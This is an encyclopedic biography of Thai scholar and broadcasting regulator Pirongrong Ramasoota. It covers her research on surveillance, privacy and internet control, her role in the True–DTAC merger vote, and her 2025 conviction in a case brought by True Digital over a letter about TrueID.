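# Pirongrong Ramasoota: Thai communication scholar, media regulator and voice on digital governance

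## Education, university career and public appointments

Pirongrong Ramasoota is a Thai communication scholar and a member of the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), Thailand's independent broadcasting and telecoms regulator. She joined the commission in April 2022, after thirty years on the staff of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, and still held the seat on 4 December 2026, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). Her research is mostly about surveillance, privacy and the control of the internet and other media. Her work as a commissioner led to a criminal case against her.

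Thais usually go by their given names, so the Thai press calls her Pirongrong. She published most of her papers and chapters from 2001 to 2007 under the surname Rananand or Ramasoota Rananand, and nearly everything since 2009 under Ramasoota. A library search for only one surname therefore misses a good part of her work.

The fullest source for Ramasoota Rananand's early career is her own CV, which often gives months as well as years. Its newest entry is an article from 2014. The only sources for the period after that are short profiles on the websites of organisations she has worked with, and these give few dates.

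### Education

Pirongrong graduated from Chulalongkorn with a first-class honours BA in English in July 1989, then worked until 1990 as a "reporter-rewriter" at *The Nation*, an English-language daily in Bangkok. She went to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on a scholarship from the East-West Center, an American institution in Honolulu that promotes exchange with Asia and the Pacific, and completed a master's degree in communication in June 1992.

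Chulalongkorn University hired Pirongrong in 1992. From 1994 to 1999 she held a Thai-Canada Rattanakosin Scholarship, funded by the Canadian International Development Agency, then Canada's foreign aid agency. She received her PhD in communication studies from Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, Canada, in June 2000.

She also took several short courses, which focused more on law and regulation than her degrees did. In July 2006 she earned a certificate in media law advocacy at Oxford. In the summer of 2010 she went to the United States on a State Department fellowship in media and journalism. In September 2011 she attended a course in broadcasting and telecoms regulation that the London School of Economics ran for the NBTC. Within a year or so she was sitting on three of the regulator's boards, and she became a commissioner about a decade after the course.

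### University career

Her CV lists her as an assistant professor in the Department of Journalism and Information, in Chulalongkorn's Faculty of Communication Arts, from 1992 onwards. This was probably her rank when she wrote the CV, applied to the whole period. Thai academics normally start as lecturers, and she had only just finished her master's in 1992.

None of the published profiles gives the years of her later promotions. She was still an assistant professor around 2014. LIRNEasia, a digital policy think tank based in Sri Lanka, describes her as a full professor in a profile that does not mention the NBTC and so presumably predates April 2022. She must therefore have become a professor within those eight years, after first becoming an associate professor if she followed the usual order of ranks.

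Her administrative posts are better documented. She headed the journalism department from June 2006 to June 2010, was deputy dean of the faculty from September 2010 to September 2012, and was a vice president of the university from 2016 to 2020. The dates for this last post come only from *Pirongrong Ramasoota (Prof. Dr.)*, a profile on the website of the International Institute of Communications (IIC), a policy forum for regulators and the communications industry. Much of the IIC text matches LIRNEasia's word for word, which suggests that both used a biography she supplied, so they count as one source where they agree.

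She also directed the Thai Media Policy Center, a research unit on media law and regulation within her faculty. Her CV omits this post, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, describes her as the centre's current director in an undated profile, *Pirongrong Ramasoota*. The foundation also says she has taught at the faculty for 20 years. Counting from 1992, that dates the profile to about 2012, which is consistent with the centre publishing her book on community radio in 2013. The dates when her directorship began and ended are unknown.

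LIRNEasia and IIC list her teaching and research fields as media policy and regulation and the social effects of information technology, with a focus on Thailand and Southeast Asia. Two of her topics, online intermediaries and over-the-top (OTT) services, come up again in her work as a regulator. An online intermediary is a company that carries or hosts what others publish online, such as an internet provider, a web forum or a social network. The policy problem is how far such a company should be held responsible for what its users post. An OTT service delivers television or video over the open internet instead of a broadcast, cable or satellite network. Broadcasting law developed around licensed networks, but an OTT service can reach the same viewers without one.

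Funding for this research came mainly from public bodies and foundations: UNESCO, Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Social Science Research Council in New York, and two Thai funders, the National Research Council of Thailand and the Thailand Research Fund. LIRNEasia's list of her funders also includes one company, Google.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–1990 | Reporter-rewriter, *The Nation* |
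| 1992 to 2022 | Faculty of Communication Arts, Chulalongkorn University (assistant professor by about 2014, full professor before April 2022) |
| 2001–2004 | Member, sub-committee on media and mass communication, UNESCO (Thailand) Office |
| 2003–2006 | Member, working committee for the UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Expression, Chulalongkorn |
| June 2006 – June 2010 | Head, Department of Journalism and Information |
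| August – October 2007 | Member, legislative committee on the public broadcasting bill |
| April 2009 – April 2010 | Member, parliamentary committee on the frequency and regulator bill |
| September 2010 – September 2012 | Deputy dean, Faculty of Communication Arts |
| About 2012 | Director, Thai Media Policy Center (start and end unknown) |
| From 2012 | Member, NBTC boards on content, community radio and self-regulation |
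| From 2012 | Board member, Privacy International and CPRsouth |
| From 2013 | Board member, AMIC |
| 2016–2020 | Vice president, Chulalongkorn University |
| From April 2022 | Commissioner, NBTC |

### Awards

Her earliest listed prize is an outstanding research award, which a Chulalongkorn research fund gave her in March 2005 for a project on regulating internet content. In February 2011 the National Research Council of Thailand honoured a study on protecting young Thais from addiction to online games. The Chulalongkorn fund gave her a teaching award in March 2013.

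Her most senior award is the council's national prize for distinguished researchers, which goes to a person rather than a single project. IIC and LIRNEasia both date it to 2017, but that year is uncertain. Chulalongkorn University's *CU Faculty Members Win National Awards for Research 2017 and Inventions 2018* (2018) lists 24 winners from the university's staff and students, and Pirongrong is not among them. The only two who received the researcher prize for 2017 were a dentist and a veterinary scientist.

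The most likely explanation is that the council presents each year's awards early in the following year. According to Mahidol University's notice to its prizewinners (2017), the 2016 awards were presented on 2 February 2017. The 2017 awards followed in February 2018. If Pirongrong received hers at the earlier ceremony, she holds the 2016 award and her profiles give the year she received it. This is an inference from the dates, since Mahidol's notice covers its own staff and doesn't confirm when she received her award.

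### Advisory work and lawmaking

Pirongrong's first appointments outside the university were with UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. From 2001 to 2004 she sat on a sub-committee on media and mass communication for the agency's Thailand office, and from 2003 to 2006 on the working committee for a UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Expression at her own faculty. A UNESCO Chair is a teaching and research programme that a university runs under the agency's name.

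By 2007, she had written or co-written four reports for a Media Reform Project financed by the Thailand Research Fund, including a 2003 study of broadcasting regulation. Her work on legislation began that year, when she served from August to October as a "commissioner" for the Thai Public Broadcasting Service Act in the National Legislative Assembly, the appointed parliament that followed the 2006 coup. "Commissioner" is the usual translation of the Thai word for a member of a legislative committee, and the role is unrelated to her current post. The Heinrich Böll Foundation calls the act Thailand's first public television law.

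Her second committee, from April 2009 to April 2010, worked on the bill that created the NBTC. Thailand's 1997 constitution had already treated broadcasting frequencies as a public resource and called for an independent body to manage them in the public interest. Legislation in 2000 provided for two regulators, one for telecoms and one for broadcasting, but political disputes over appointments hampered the plan. The 2010 Act gave both jobs to a single agency, the NBTC, which was established on 20 December that year.

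She therefore helped to shape the law behind the regulator twelve years before she joined it, though her seat on the committee does not show how much of the text came from her. She had a definite interest in at least one of the law's subjects, community radio, meaning small local stations. From August 2008 to July 2010 she held an American grant to work out a democratic regulatory framework for it, which overlapped with her committee work for a full year. In 2012 she joined the NBTC's boards on community radio, content and self-regulation, though these positions did not make her a commissioner.

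Her international posts also grew out of research. She worked with Privacy International, a campaigning organisation in London, on a project about privacy in Asia from March 2010 to March 2012, and joined its board in 2012. She also joined the boards of CPRsouth, a network for communication policy researchers in developing countries, in 2012 and the Asian Media Information and Communication Center (AMIC), a regional body for media research, in 2013. LIRNEasia describes her as a Chulalongkorn professor but refers to all three board seats in the past tense, so she had probably left them before she became a regulator.

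### The NBTC and her seat on it

The NBTC assigns radio frequencies and oversees the companies that use them, from television channels to mobile networks. A board of commissioners makes decisions, and a permanent staff, the Office of the NBTC, carries them out under a secretary-general. The IIC describes Pirongrong as one of six commissioners. The board in 2026 has seven members, including the chair.

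Whether the NBTC has a chair is in dispute. On 21 July 2026 its selection committee ruled that its chair, the physician Sarana Boonbaichaiyapruck, could no longer serve, after complaints that he had been an employee of a state body. He sued to annul the ruling, lost in the Central Administrative Court and appealed. He continued to act as chair, and on 30 September the committee told him to stop within seven days or face a fine of 50,000 baht a day.

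By October the board was holding rival meetings. Sarana called off one that no other commissioner attended, while his six colleagues held their own and approved a plan for the future of digital television, according to Bangkokbiznews (October 2026).

Post Today's report on the chair's legal position (2026) describes the dispute as of 6 December. On 27 November the Supreme Administrative Court rejected the selection committee's request for an interim order against Sarana. He took this as support, and argued in a memo of 3 December that he keeps his full powers until a royal command removes him. Wat Tingsamit, a former senior judge of the Supreme Court, instead reads the order as meaning that the court saw no need to suspend Sarana because the July ruling already bars him from acting. Five commissioners met on 2 December and chose one of their number, Thanapant Raicharoen, as acting chair by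 three votes. A written objection followed. The Constitutional Court is due to rule on the underlying law on 24 December 2026.

Pirongrong also faces complaints in the dispute. According to reports on 2 December 2026, someone asked the National Anti-Corruption Commission to examine whether she took payment as an adviser to a research programme at Nakhon Pathom Rajabhat University, a state institution, in 2023, when she was already a commissioner. Two days later, Bangkokbiznews reported that Kittinan Khamkhun, an activist for community enterprises in digital farming, had petitioned the prime minister over the same alleged payments. The law bars commissioners from certain paid roles in state bodies. Pirongrong could lose her seat if this work made her an employee or adviser of one, which remains unresolved. Kittinan says Sarana's opponents used the same provision against Sarana, and he wants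 both held to the same standard.

As of 4 December 2026, no authority had announced a finding on these allegations. Bangkokbiznews notes that the petition asks for an inquiry and does not establish that she broke the law.

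## Research on surveillance, privacy and internet control in Thailand

Pirongrong's early research was about government files and identity cards, at a time when few Thais were online. Most of her later work on the internet also examines how the Thai state watches people and controls what they publish, and how weakly the law restrains it.

### State records

In 1998 she published an article in the journal *Information Technology for Development* on the Population Information Network, the Interior Ministry's computerised population register. Ramasoota's *State Surveillance, Privacy and Social Control in Thailand (1350-1998)* (2000), her Simon Fraser dissertation, has a chapter on the same system. (Later works, including her own, cite the dissertation with the dates 1358–1997.)

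The ministry built the network in two stages. From 1983 to 1988 it issued personal identification numbers and set up a central population database. From 1996 it moved some of the data processing out of the centre and issued identity cards with a magnetic stripe, in a programme planned to run until 2001. The ministry's Registration Administration Bureau kept the records, and other government bodies could apply to examine a citizen's file. The card also had a commercial side, and the dissertation includes a magazine advertisement for a combined cash card and identity card.

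She called all this "bureaucratic surveillance". Social theorists use "surveillance" for the routine records an office keeps to track a whole population, as well as in the everyday sense of police following a suspect. "Bureaucratic" also has a Thai meaning, because political scientists use the term "bureaucratic polity" for the Thailand that emerged after the 1932 coup, where military and civilian officials governed with few outside checks.

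The dissertation places the network in a history that starts with the kingdom of Ayutthaya. Pirongrong asked whether Western theories of surveillance help explain the Thai state, and whether the usual case for privacy, which rests on liberal democratic ideas, applies in Thailand. She combined documentary history with case studies of the registration bureau and the police criminal records division, which had a computer system for matching fingerprints. She also interviewed officials and members of the public, ran focus groups and analysed the relevant laws.

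In Ramasoota's account, the turning point was the late nineteenth century. Until then the Siamese crown had only rudimentary means of social control. Under pressure from Western powers, it modernised its administration and introduced civil registration. The absolute monarchy relied on registration, as did the officials who later governed in the name of internal security. From the late 1980s a growing civil society weakened their hold, but the drive to industrialise also filled government offices with computers when hardly anyone was thinking about privacy. Ramasoota concludes that computerised records helped to entrench state domination and social injustice, including in elections, employment and health.

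Thailand was already working on a data protection law, largely because of international policy and the wish to become an "information society". Pirongrong doubted that such rules would be enough. She put more hope in critical scholarship and public education, which might give people ways to resist.

Two case studies can show how officials collected and shared records. They are weaker evidence of how much injustice the records caused, because the patterns Pirongrong describes predate the computers. She also depended on both agencies for access.

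She also meant the dissertation to break with her own discipline. In the preface she complains that Thai communication research followed a supposedly neutral American model that ignored history. She blames American funding and the fact that most Thai scholars in the field trained in the United States, as she did for her master's degree in Hawaii.

### Privacy

In 2001 she published an article in the Thai humanities journal *Manusya* about the philosophy of privacy and the search for a Thai perception of it. According to her, privacy in traditional Thailand (*khwam pen yu suan tua*, roughly "living privately") applied mainly to the space that a family shares, whereas the Western idea is of a right that each person holds alone. The difference matters for policy because an idea of privacy based on the household does little to protect an individual member when a ministry keeps a file on them.

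She also held focus groups on privacy with people in Bangkok and used the results in a 2007 book chapter, reprinted as Rananand's *Information Privacy in a Surveillance State* (2008). *Thailand*, a country profile from about 2011 by the OpenNet Initiative, a Canadian-American project that tested internet censorship, summarizes the findings. Participants from higher social classes understood information privacy better and worried more about what others did with their data. Poorer participants were more concerned with making ends meet. They were also less likely to challenge surveillance, because they knew less about the technology and felt powerless against the state.

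These were probably the groups she had assembled for her dissertation, at short notice and with help from people she knew. The class difference is therefore a lead for further research rather than a measurement. It also has three possible explanations: people may not value privacy much, may not know what the state collects, or may know and see no point in objecting. The public education she recommended would mainly help with the second.

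Pirongrong and Sopark Panichpapiboon, a lecturer at the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce, later conducted a survey on some of the same topics. They wanted to find out how aware Thais were of privacy online and offline, and what leaders of civil organisations thought about it. They published the survey in English in 2014 as *Online Privacy in Thailand*, and there is a Thai article with nearly the same title.

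Offline, their respondents were highly aware of privacy when it came to voting, police intrusion and physical privacy. They were much less aware of it when companies processed their data or the state introduced smart identity cards. Online, awareness varied with sex, age and education, and with how much and how long people had used the internet. The abstract doesn't give the direction or strength of these links. The civil leaders all thought that social networks had worn away the line between public and private, because people who post something lose control over where it goes.

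The low score for smart cards fits the OpenNet Initiative's observation that Thais generally regard such systems as part of ordinary civil registration. But "awareness" is hard to measure here, because someone who knows exactly what is on the card and doesn't mind could look much like someone who has never thought about it.

Thailand had no general data protection law when these studies came out. A draft had existed since 1996, but parliament did not pass an act until 2019.

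### "Regulation by code"

Pirongrong's main English-language account of internet control is a chapter in Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues' *Access Contested* (2011), the OpenNet Initiative's book on censorship and resistance in Asia. In the chapter, she examines how Thailand regulated political content online after the military coup of 19 September 2006, and how civil society reacted. She analysed laws and policies and interviewed regulators, policymakers and activists.

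Her framework comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that four things constrain people online: law, through punishment; social norms, through stigma; markets, through price; and architecture, the way engineers build the network. He called their combined effect "code". He thought architecture was the most influential of the four, but noted that governments can change it through law. Pirongrong added a Marxist idea about ruling ideology. She argued that in restrictive countries, whoever writes the code uses it to promote the ruling class's views and exclude other views.

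In Thailand the law came first. The information ministry had filtered websites since 2002 without a clear legal basis. In 2007 a legislature appointed by the junta passed the Computer Crime Act, which let officials apply to the courts for blocking orders. The OpenNet Initiative gives these figures:

| Year | Court orders | Web addresses covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 | 13 | 2,071 |
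| 2009 | 64 | 28,705 |
| 2010 | 39 | 43,908 |

(The number of orders for 2010 is what remains of the initiative's total of 117.)

The Act then required service providers to log their users for 90 days, which meant identifying people before letting them online. From 2008, an automatic filter also operated at the international gateways of CAT Telecom, a state enterprise. The company had commissioned it from computer scientists at Kasetsart University in Bangkok, and the public learned of it only through research connected with the OpenNet Initiative.

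The social norm in her account is reverence for the king. Thai law punishes lèse-majesté, insulting the monarchy, with three to fifteen years in prison. In *Access Contested*, Pirongrong writes that lèse-majesté was the offence the authorities used most often against internet users and providers under the Computer Crime Act. Ordinary users also policed comments about the monarchy. A Facebook page called Social Sanction collected and publicised offending comments, and one teenage girl lost her place at a prestigious university after it exposed her posts.

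Pirongrong's summary of the Thai system lists law, architecture and norms, but not the market, Lessig's fourth constraint. Yet the state also had influence through the market. The OpenNet Initiative, citing a chapter she published in 2003, reports that the state-owned CAT Telecom held 35 percent of the shares in half of the country's internet providers.

Her account gives a large part to the civic groups that resisted. The Thai Netizen Network, a small internet freedom organisation, campaigned against censorship. Other activists moved their sites abroad or gave out software for bypassing the filters. Because of this resistance, she calls the Thai internet "contested" rather than simply state-controlled.

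Technical tests from the same period suggest that the control was patchy. In April 2010, during the protests of the "red shirts", who supported the ousted prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, the government issued an emergency decree and a list of 36 websites to block. The OpenNet Initiative tested two large providers. One blocked only 10 addresses from the list and the other 23. The state-run provider, TOTNET, filtered almost twice as many sites overall as its private competitor, TRUE. A system that missed so much of its own list is hard to describe as a single "code", unless most of the work happened somewhere other than the filters. (Pirongrong held a research grant under the initiative from 2008 to 2010, so its findings are not an outside check on hers.)

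### Liability for what users post

Much of that work fell to website owners. Pirongrong examined their position in the Thai case study for Gasser and Schulz's *Governance of Online Intermediaries* (2015), a comparison of eight jurisdictions published by Harvard's Berkman Center. The United States and the European Union protect online intermediaries from liability for users' content under certain conditions. In Thailand, by contrast, a provider who intentionally supports or consents to a content offence faces the same penalty under Section 15 of the Computer Crime Act as the person who posted the content, up to five years in prison.

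She had two main objections to the law. It treated a company that only carries traffic the same as one that runs a forum, and no ministerial order explained what counted as false or dangerous information or how long a host had to remove a post after a warning.

In one case, users of a web forum run by Prachatai, an independent online newspaper, posted ten comments that the authorities considered insulting to the monarchy. After the police notified the newspaper, its staff deleted most of the comments, but one stayed up for 20 days. Prosecutors charged the moderator, Chiranuch Premchaiporn, under Section 15.

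In 2012 the Criminal Court accepted that the Act set no deadline and that it would be unfair to expect her to delete posts in advance. It still convicted her, because it treated her delay in acting as consent. She received an eight-month suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 baht, about 680 dollars. Prachatai closed the forum because it couldn't afford to monitor it around the clock.

A host has good reason to delete too much. It loses little by removing a lawful comment, but it can be convicted of a crime for leaving an unlawful one up for an unspecified number of days. Prachatai went further and closed its comment forum.

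Part of Pirongrong's account of the case is doubtful. She dates Chiranuch's arrest to September 2010 and links the flood of posts to the army's crackdown on the red shirts that May. But according to the OpenNet Initiative, the first charges over the comments came in March 2009, so the comments must predate the crackdown. It says the 2010 arrest involved an interview with a man who had refused to stand for the royal anthem in a cinema. It also reports that Chiranuch said she had removed the comments immediately after the first police notice.

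In the case study, Pirongrong also writes, incorrectly, that blocking grew from two web addresses in 2007 to more than 74,000 in 2012. Her source is a 2010 report, and the higher figure matches the OpenNet Initiative's combined total for 2007 to 2010.

For the same study, she interviewed about 20 Thai intermediaries between April and June 2014, ranging from network operators to news sites and forums. (She gives the total as 20, but her breakdown adds to 21.) Several results support her argument. Eight of the intermediaries often or always filtered content on their own initiative, most commonly to avoid lawsuits. Lèse-majesté topped the list of removed content for every type of company. Content providers disliked the law most, especially those that published investigative reporting or depended on users' posts. At least five companies needed specialised staff to look for illegal content.

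Most of the companies, however, found the burden acceptable in normal times, and most said they never removed harmful but legal content just because an official or a user asked them to. If that is true, overblocking was less common than the Prachatai case suggests. But the interviews included neither the sites that had already given up nor the American platforms. The army also seized power on 22 May, halfway through the interviews, which may have made some people more careful about what they told a researcher, even anonymously.

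She had already taken a more technical approach to overblocking. Navanopparatskul, Sinthupinyo and Ramasoota describe software for investigating censorship on Pantip.com, a popular Thai forum, in *Debunking Intermediary Censorship Framework in Social Media* (2017), a reprint of a 2013 article. They wanted to know which criteria the site applied, what it removed, and whether it removed more than the law required.

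The government later dealt with some of the vagueness she had criticised. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* describes an amended Computer Crime Act, in force from May 2017, and a decree with clearer procedures for removing content. Intermediaries could still face criminal charges. A later decree set time limits starting at 24 hours, which the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, condemned as draconian. A fixed deadline makes the host's obligations clearer, but if it is very short, the host has no time to judge whether a complaint is justified and may delete just as much as before.

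Her other objection still has supporters. The Thai Netizen Network, whose proposals she describes in the case study, wanted to exempt companies that have nothing to do with content from liability and to base other companies' liability on how close they are to the content. Leankattava makes a similar case in *General Monitoring Obligations in Thailand* for a "mere conduit" rule, which protects companies that only transmit information.

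### Community radio and streaming

Community radio had almost the opposite problem, because the stations needed rules that would give them a secure legal place. Pirongrong calls for an "enabling" framework in the title of her 2013 book. The stations' position was precarious while she was working on the project behind the book. In *Access Contested*, she records that the authorities raided community radio stations during the 2010 protests.

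Her article on OTT services was published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* in 2021. A year later she joined the commission that had to decide how far its broadcasting rules applied to such services. The question soon arose in practice in the dispute over TrueID, the streaming platform of a True Corporation subsidiary.

### State power and self-regulation

Pirongrong's work on community radio and broadcasting law shows that she accepts regulation in principle. In her writing on the internet, she objects to power that officials can use at their own discretion, under vague laws and with little public scrutiny. She cites national security most often because it can cover almost anything, including criticism of a government.

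Self-regulation is the harder part of her position. In the 2015 case study, she describes forums where users report bad posts under the site's published guidelines, and she treats this as a kind of community effort. She also lists providers' responses to the Computer Crime Act, which included copying its provisions into their own codes of ethics and terms of service. When a site removes a post under its own rules, it can therefore be hard to tell from outside whether it is following its users' standards or protecting itself from prosecution.

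The junta used this ambiguity in 2014. In July it threatened to ban any media outlet that disobeyed its orders on content. After a few days of protest, it dropped the threat and sent problem cases to the media's own professional bodies instead.

The day after the coup, the junta summoned 108 internet providers to the offices of the regulator, the NBTC, and told them to block anything that violated the junta's orders. Pirongrong had joined three of the NBTC's boards two years earlier.

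## Work as a broadcasting regulator and the TrueID prosecution

As a commissioner, Pirongrong votes on telecoms as well as broadcasting. She also headed the NBTC's broadcasting subcommittee, and a 2023 letter that came out of its work led to her prosecution. The company that took her to court belonged to a group whose merger plans she had opposed a few months earlier.

### The True–DTAC merger

On 20 October 2022, six months after she joined the NBTC, its board voted three to two to let True Corporation merge with Total Access Communication (DTAC). The companies were Thailand's second- and third-largest mobile operators. The meeting lasted more than 11 hours.

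Two commissioners cast those three votes. According to Thai PBS World's *NBTC board member explains why she opposes True DTAC merger* (2022), the chairman, Sarana, and one of the other four commissioners "acknowledged" the plan. Pirongrong and Supat Suphachalasai voted against it, and the fifth commissioner abstained because he found the law unclear. Sarana then broke the tie with a second vote.

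The board "acknowledged" the merger because the majority believed the NBTC had no authority to approve or reject it, as Thai PBS World explained in *What lies ahead after NBTC decision to allow controversial True-Dtac merger?* (2022). Prinya Thaewanarumitkul, a law lecturer at Thammasat University, objected that the NBTC's own legal subcommittee had said the commission had authority to consider the plan. The board still required the companies, as conditions, to cut prices by 12 percent within 90 days and keep their two brands separate for three years.

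Pirongrong explained her vote on Facebook the next day. By her figures, True's mobile subsidiary had 31.99 percent of the market and DTAC's had 17.41 percent, so together they would have 49.40 percent, and one rival, AIS, would have nearly all the rest. The Nation's *True-Dtac merger deal born after 9 months* (2022) puts the merged company's share higher, at 54 percent of subscribers, but by either figure two companies would control the market.

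She also cited a study by SCF Associates, a foreign consultancy, which found that the merger would probably do consumers more harm than good and that some of the proposed safeguards would fail. Prices were likely to rise. She doubted the conditions would restore competition and thought the NBTC might have to go to court to enforce them. In her view, the merger also conflicted with several sections of the constitution and with the NBTC's own telecoms plan, which was meant to promote competition.

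Her best argument was probably that allowing the merger would be almost impossible to reverse. Most Thais already had a mobile phone, so a new company would struggle to find customers. She pointed to Mexico and the Philippines, where competition had been hard to revive once only one or two operators were left. A regulator can later reconsider a merger it wrongly blocked, but to undo one it wrongly allowed, it would have to break up a working company.

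She was also concerned about one company's ties to a conglomerate powerful in Thai wholesaling and retailing. She named neither, but Thai PBS World understood the conglomerate to be Charoen Pokphand (CP), which controls True.

### The complaints about TrueID

The companies completed the merger in March 2023. That year, consumers complained to the NBTC that TrueID, the streaming platform of True Corporation's subsidiary True Digital Group, was inserting advertisements into free-to-air television channels that it relayed. The NBTC's "Must Carry" rule requires television platforms to carry the free-to-air channels without altering them or adding advertisements. The rule is meant to give all viewers equal access to those channels.

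Pirongrong chaired two subcommittee meetings on the complaints. The NBTC then sent 127 holders of radio and television licences a letter signed by its acting deputy secretary-general. TrueID did not receive the letter, because it had no NBTC licence.

Accounts of the letter differ. According to Thai PBS World's *Court ruling to imprison NBTC member a threat to consumer protection* (2025), it asked broadcasters to check which platforms carried their programmes and stressed the Must Carry rule. According to the Bangkok Post's *Broadcast regulator given jail term over dispute with True* (2025), it also told them that True Digital was not permitted to operate an OTT service. Slides on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications give a similar account. But an earlier Bangkok Post article, *Court to rule on True lawsuit against NBTC*, attributes this account to the company's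 complaint, which said the order to send the letter was given in March 2023.

The wording matters because a regulator can properly remind broadcasters of the conditions on their own licences, but telling them that a business partner is operating without permission is more serious, especially if there is no such permission to obtain.

### True Digital's case and her defence

True Digital sued Pirongrong on 14 March 2024 in the Central Criminal Court for Corruption and Misconduct Cases. It accused her of breaching Section 157 of the Criminal Code, which punishes officials for wrongful exercise or neglect of duty. Thai law lets an injured party bring a criminal case without waiting for a public prosecutor.

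True Digital argued that TrueID did not need the NBTC's permission because the NBTC had not issued any rules for OTT platforms. The company said the letter could make broadcasters think TrueID was illegal and stop supplying their channels, and that it had damaged the company's reputation and its relations with them. The press accounts mostly describe the commercial harm as a risk, and none names a broadcaster that withdrew.

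Pirongrong said she was doing her duty to protect consumers. In March 2024 she told the broadcaster Thai PBS that she had not meant to single out True Digital and that the NBTC had also warned another company, which she declined to name. According to Thai PBS World, the subcommittee's position at the trial was that the Must Carry rule obliged it to act and that it had no bias against TrueID.

The company also asked the court to suspend Pirongrong from her duties during the trial, but the court refused in April 2024. A month later, The Nation's *Court dismisses True's lawsuit against NBTC member* (2024) reported that the court had dismissed the whole complaint for lack of evidence. The report was probably a garbled account of the refusal to suspend her, since the case went on to judgment.

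### The judgment of 6 February 2025

On 6 February 2025 the court found Pirongrong guilty and sentenced her to two years in prison. It saw no reason to suspend the sentence.

The court reasoned in part that no law required an OTT service to have an NBTC licence, and that sending the letter was hasty and had damaged TrueID.

According to The Nation's *NBTC commissioner jailed for abuse of authority against TrueID* (2025), witnesses testified that Pirongrong had told the NBTC's staff to hurry the letter out and had spoken of a "sudden attack" that could topple a telecom giant. The court treated these words as clear evidence that she meant to harass the company, and said that the defence had produced nothing to counter the testimony. Where The Nation translates her words as "sudden attack", Prachatai English has "backstabbing", which sounds considerably worse.

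The court also found that she had falsified the minutes of a meeting. Prinya, who by then directed Thammasat's law centre, asked why the court regarded approving minutes as forgery and what evidence it had. He stressed that his view was preliminary, because the court had not yet released the full judgment.

Prinya also questioned the conviction as a whole. He argued that Section 157 requires dishonesty, but the section also covers an official who wrongfully uses a power to harm someone, which is closer to what the court found. He also argued that the deputy secretary-general, not Pirongrong, had signed the letter, but who signed it matters less if Pirongrong ordered it.

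The remark about a giant is more open to dispute. According to the news report *Concerns voiced about repercussions of broadcast regulator*, former NBTC commissioner Prawit Leesathapornwongsa said that it is a common Thai phrase for an underdog beating a stronger opponent, and that the court should have considered the atmosphere and context of a private meeting. An official who expects a hard fight with a large company might well talk like that while trying to enforce a rule. But Prawit's explanation does not cover the alleged "sudden attack" or the instruction to hurry, which the court considered together with the remark.

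The court granted Pirongrong bail while she appealed, on condition that she stay in the country. The Bangkok Post reported bail of 300,000 baht, while Prachatai English reported 120,000. Bail also protected her NBTC seat, which she could have lost if she had gone to prison. An unnamed source at the NBTC told the Bangkok Post that she might still face legal risks if she voted on matters involving True Corporation during the appeal.

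Searches in Thai and English up to early December 2026 found no appeal ruling.

### Whether the rules reached TrueID

The trial court based its view of the letter on the fact that OTT services did not require a licence, but whether TrueID needed one is only part of the legal problem. Pirongrong knew the field well, having published an article on such services in 2021.

The NBTC clearly had authority over the broadcasters that received the letter. It could tell them to follow their licence conditions, and could probably ask them to check what happened to their channels on other platforms. Its authority over a platform that held no licence is less clear. The Must Carry rule applied to television platforms in general terms, but True Digital maintained that the NBTC had not yet issued any rules for OTT services.

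Prinya thought that the constitution partly filled this gap. He said Section 60 gives the NBTC a duty to prevent unfair exploitation of consumers, even without a specific law on OTT platforms. This is a reasonable argument for writing rules, but a weaker basis for telling broadcasters that a particular company lacks permission.

Four months after the conviction, the Supreme Administrative Court, in a different branch of the judiciary, took a broader view of the NBTC's powers. A user of an OTT television app had sued the regulator for failing to control advertisements that viewers were forced to watch before and during programmes. The Central Administrative Court declined to hear the case, but the Supreme Administrative Court accepted it on 10 June 2025. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reports in *Thai Court Accepts Case with Implications for OTT Television Services* (2025) that the court considered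 OTT television subject to the same regulatory framework as other television, whether it arrives by radio frequency, cable or internet.

The two courts don't necessarily contradict each other. The 2010 Act that created the NBTC may give it power over OTT television, even though the NBTC has never used that power to require licences. If so, the regulator could make rules for TrueID but had not yet done so in 2023. Also, the Supreme Administrative Court only allowed the case to proceed and did not decide whether the NBTC had neglected its duty.

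The NBTC was still in an awkward position, because one court had convicted a commissioner over a letter about advertisements on a streaming service, while another was prepared to hear a claim that the regulator had done too little about the same kind of advertising.

### Would the ruling deter regulators?

Consumer advocates had supported Pirongrong throughout. The Thailand Consumers Council said in a statement that she had committed no offence and was only doing her job, according to The Nation's *Academics, media back telecom watchdog's fight against telecom giant*. After the judgment, the council's secretary-general, Saree Aongsomwang, said she had to respect the judges' decision but feared it would discourage other commissioners from protecting consumers.

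Prawit, who once headed the NBTC's consumer protection subcommittee, said that commissioners and staff get the same pay whether they work hard or do nothing, so the threat of prison gives them a strong reason to do nothing. He thought they might also become more careful about what they say in meetings, and that other broadcasters might copy True Digital and sue.

Sakon Waranyuwattana, a former chairman of Thailand's Trade Competition Commission, compared the case to a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" meant to intimidate people who speak out on public matters. A student committee at Pirongrong's old faculty raised the same concern. The comparison is imperfect because Pirongrong was an official using public power, and companies need some way to challenge officials who misuse it. But they could ask an administrative court to cancel a decision, whereas a criminal case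 threatens the official personally and is much more likely to make colleagues cautious.

All these warnings date from the days after the judgment, so they are predictions. Pirongrong did not become noticeably quieter, as her part in the 2026 board dispute shows, but other officials might not respond as she did, particularly staff who have to sign the letters.

Section 157 is also a common threat in disputes over the NBTC, and not only from large companies. After the 2022 merger vote, an opposition politician promised to ask the anti-corruption commission whether NBTC commissioners had broken it. Prinya, who criticised Pirongrong's conviction under the section, warned the prime minister in July 2026 that he might breach it if he mishandled the chairman's removal, according to Thairath (2026).

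Pirongrong was a defendant in a second case under the same section, over a dispute inside the NBTC. The NBTC Office had spent 600 million baht from a research fund on the Thai broadcasting rights to the 2022 World Cup. Pirongrong and two other commissioners appointed a subcommittee to investigate, and in 2023 it concluded that the payment might have broken the rules on using the fund. The board then opened disciplinary proceedings against the acting secretary-general, Trairat Wiriyasirikul, and removed him from that post. He sued Pirongrong, three other commissioners and the official who replaced him.

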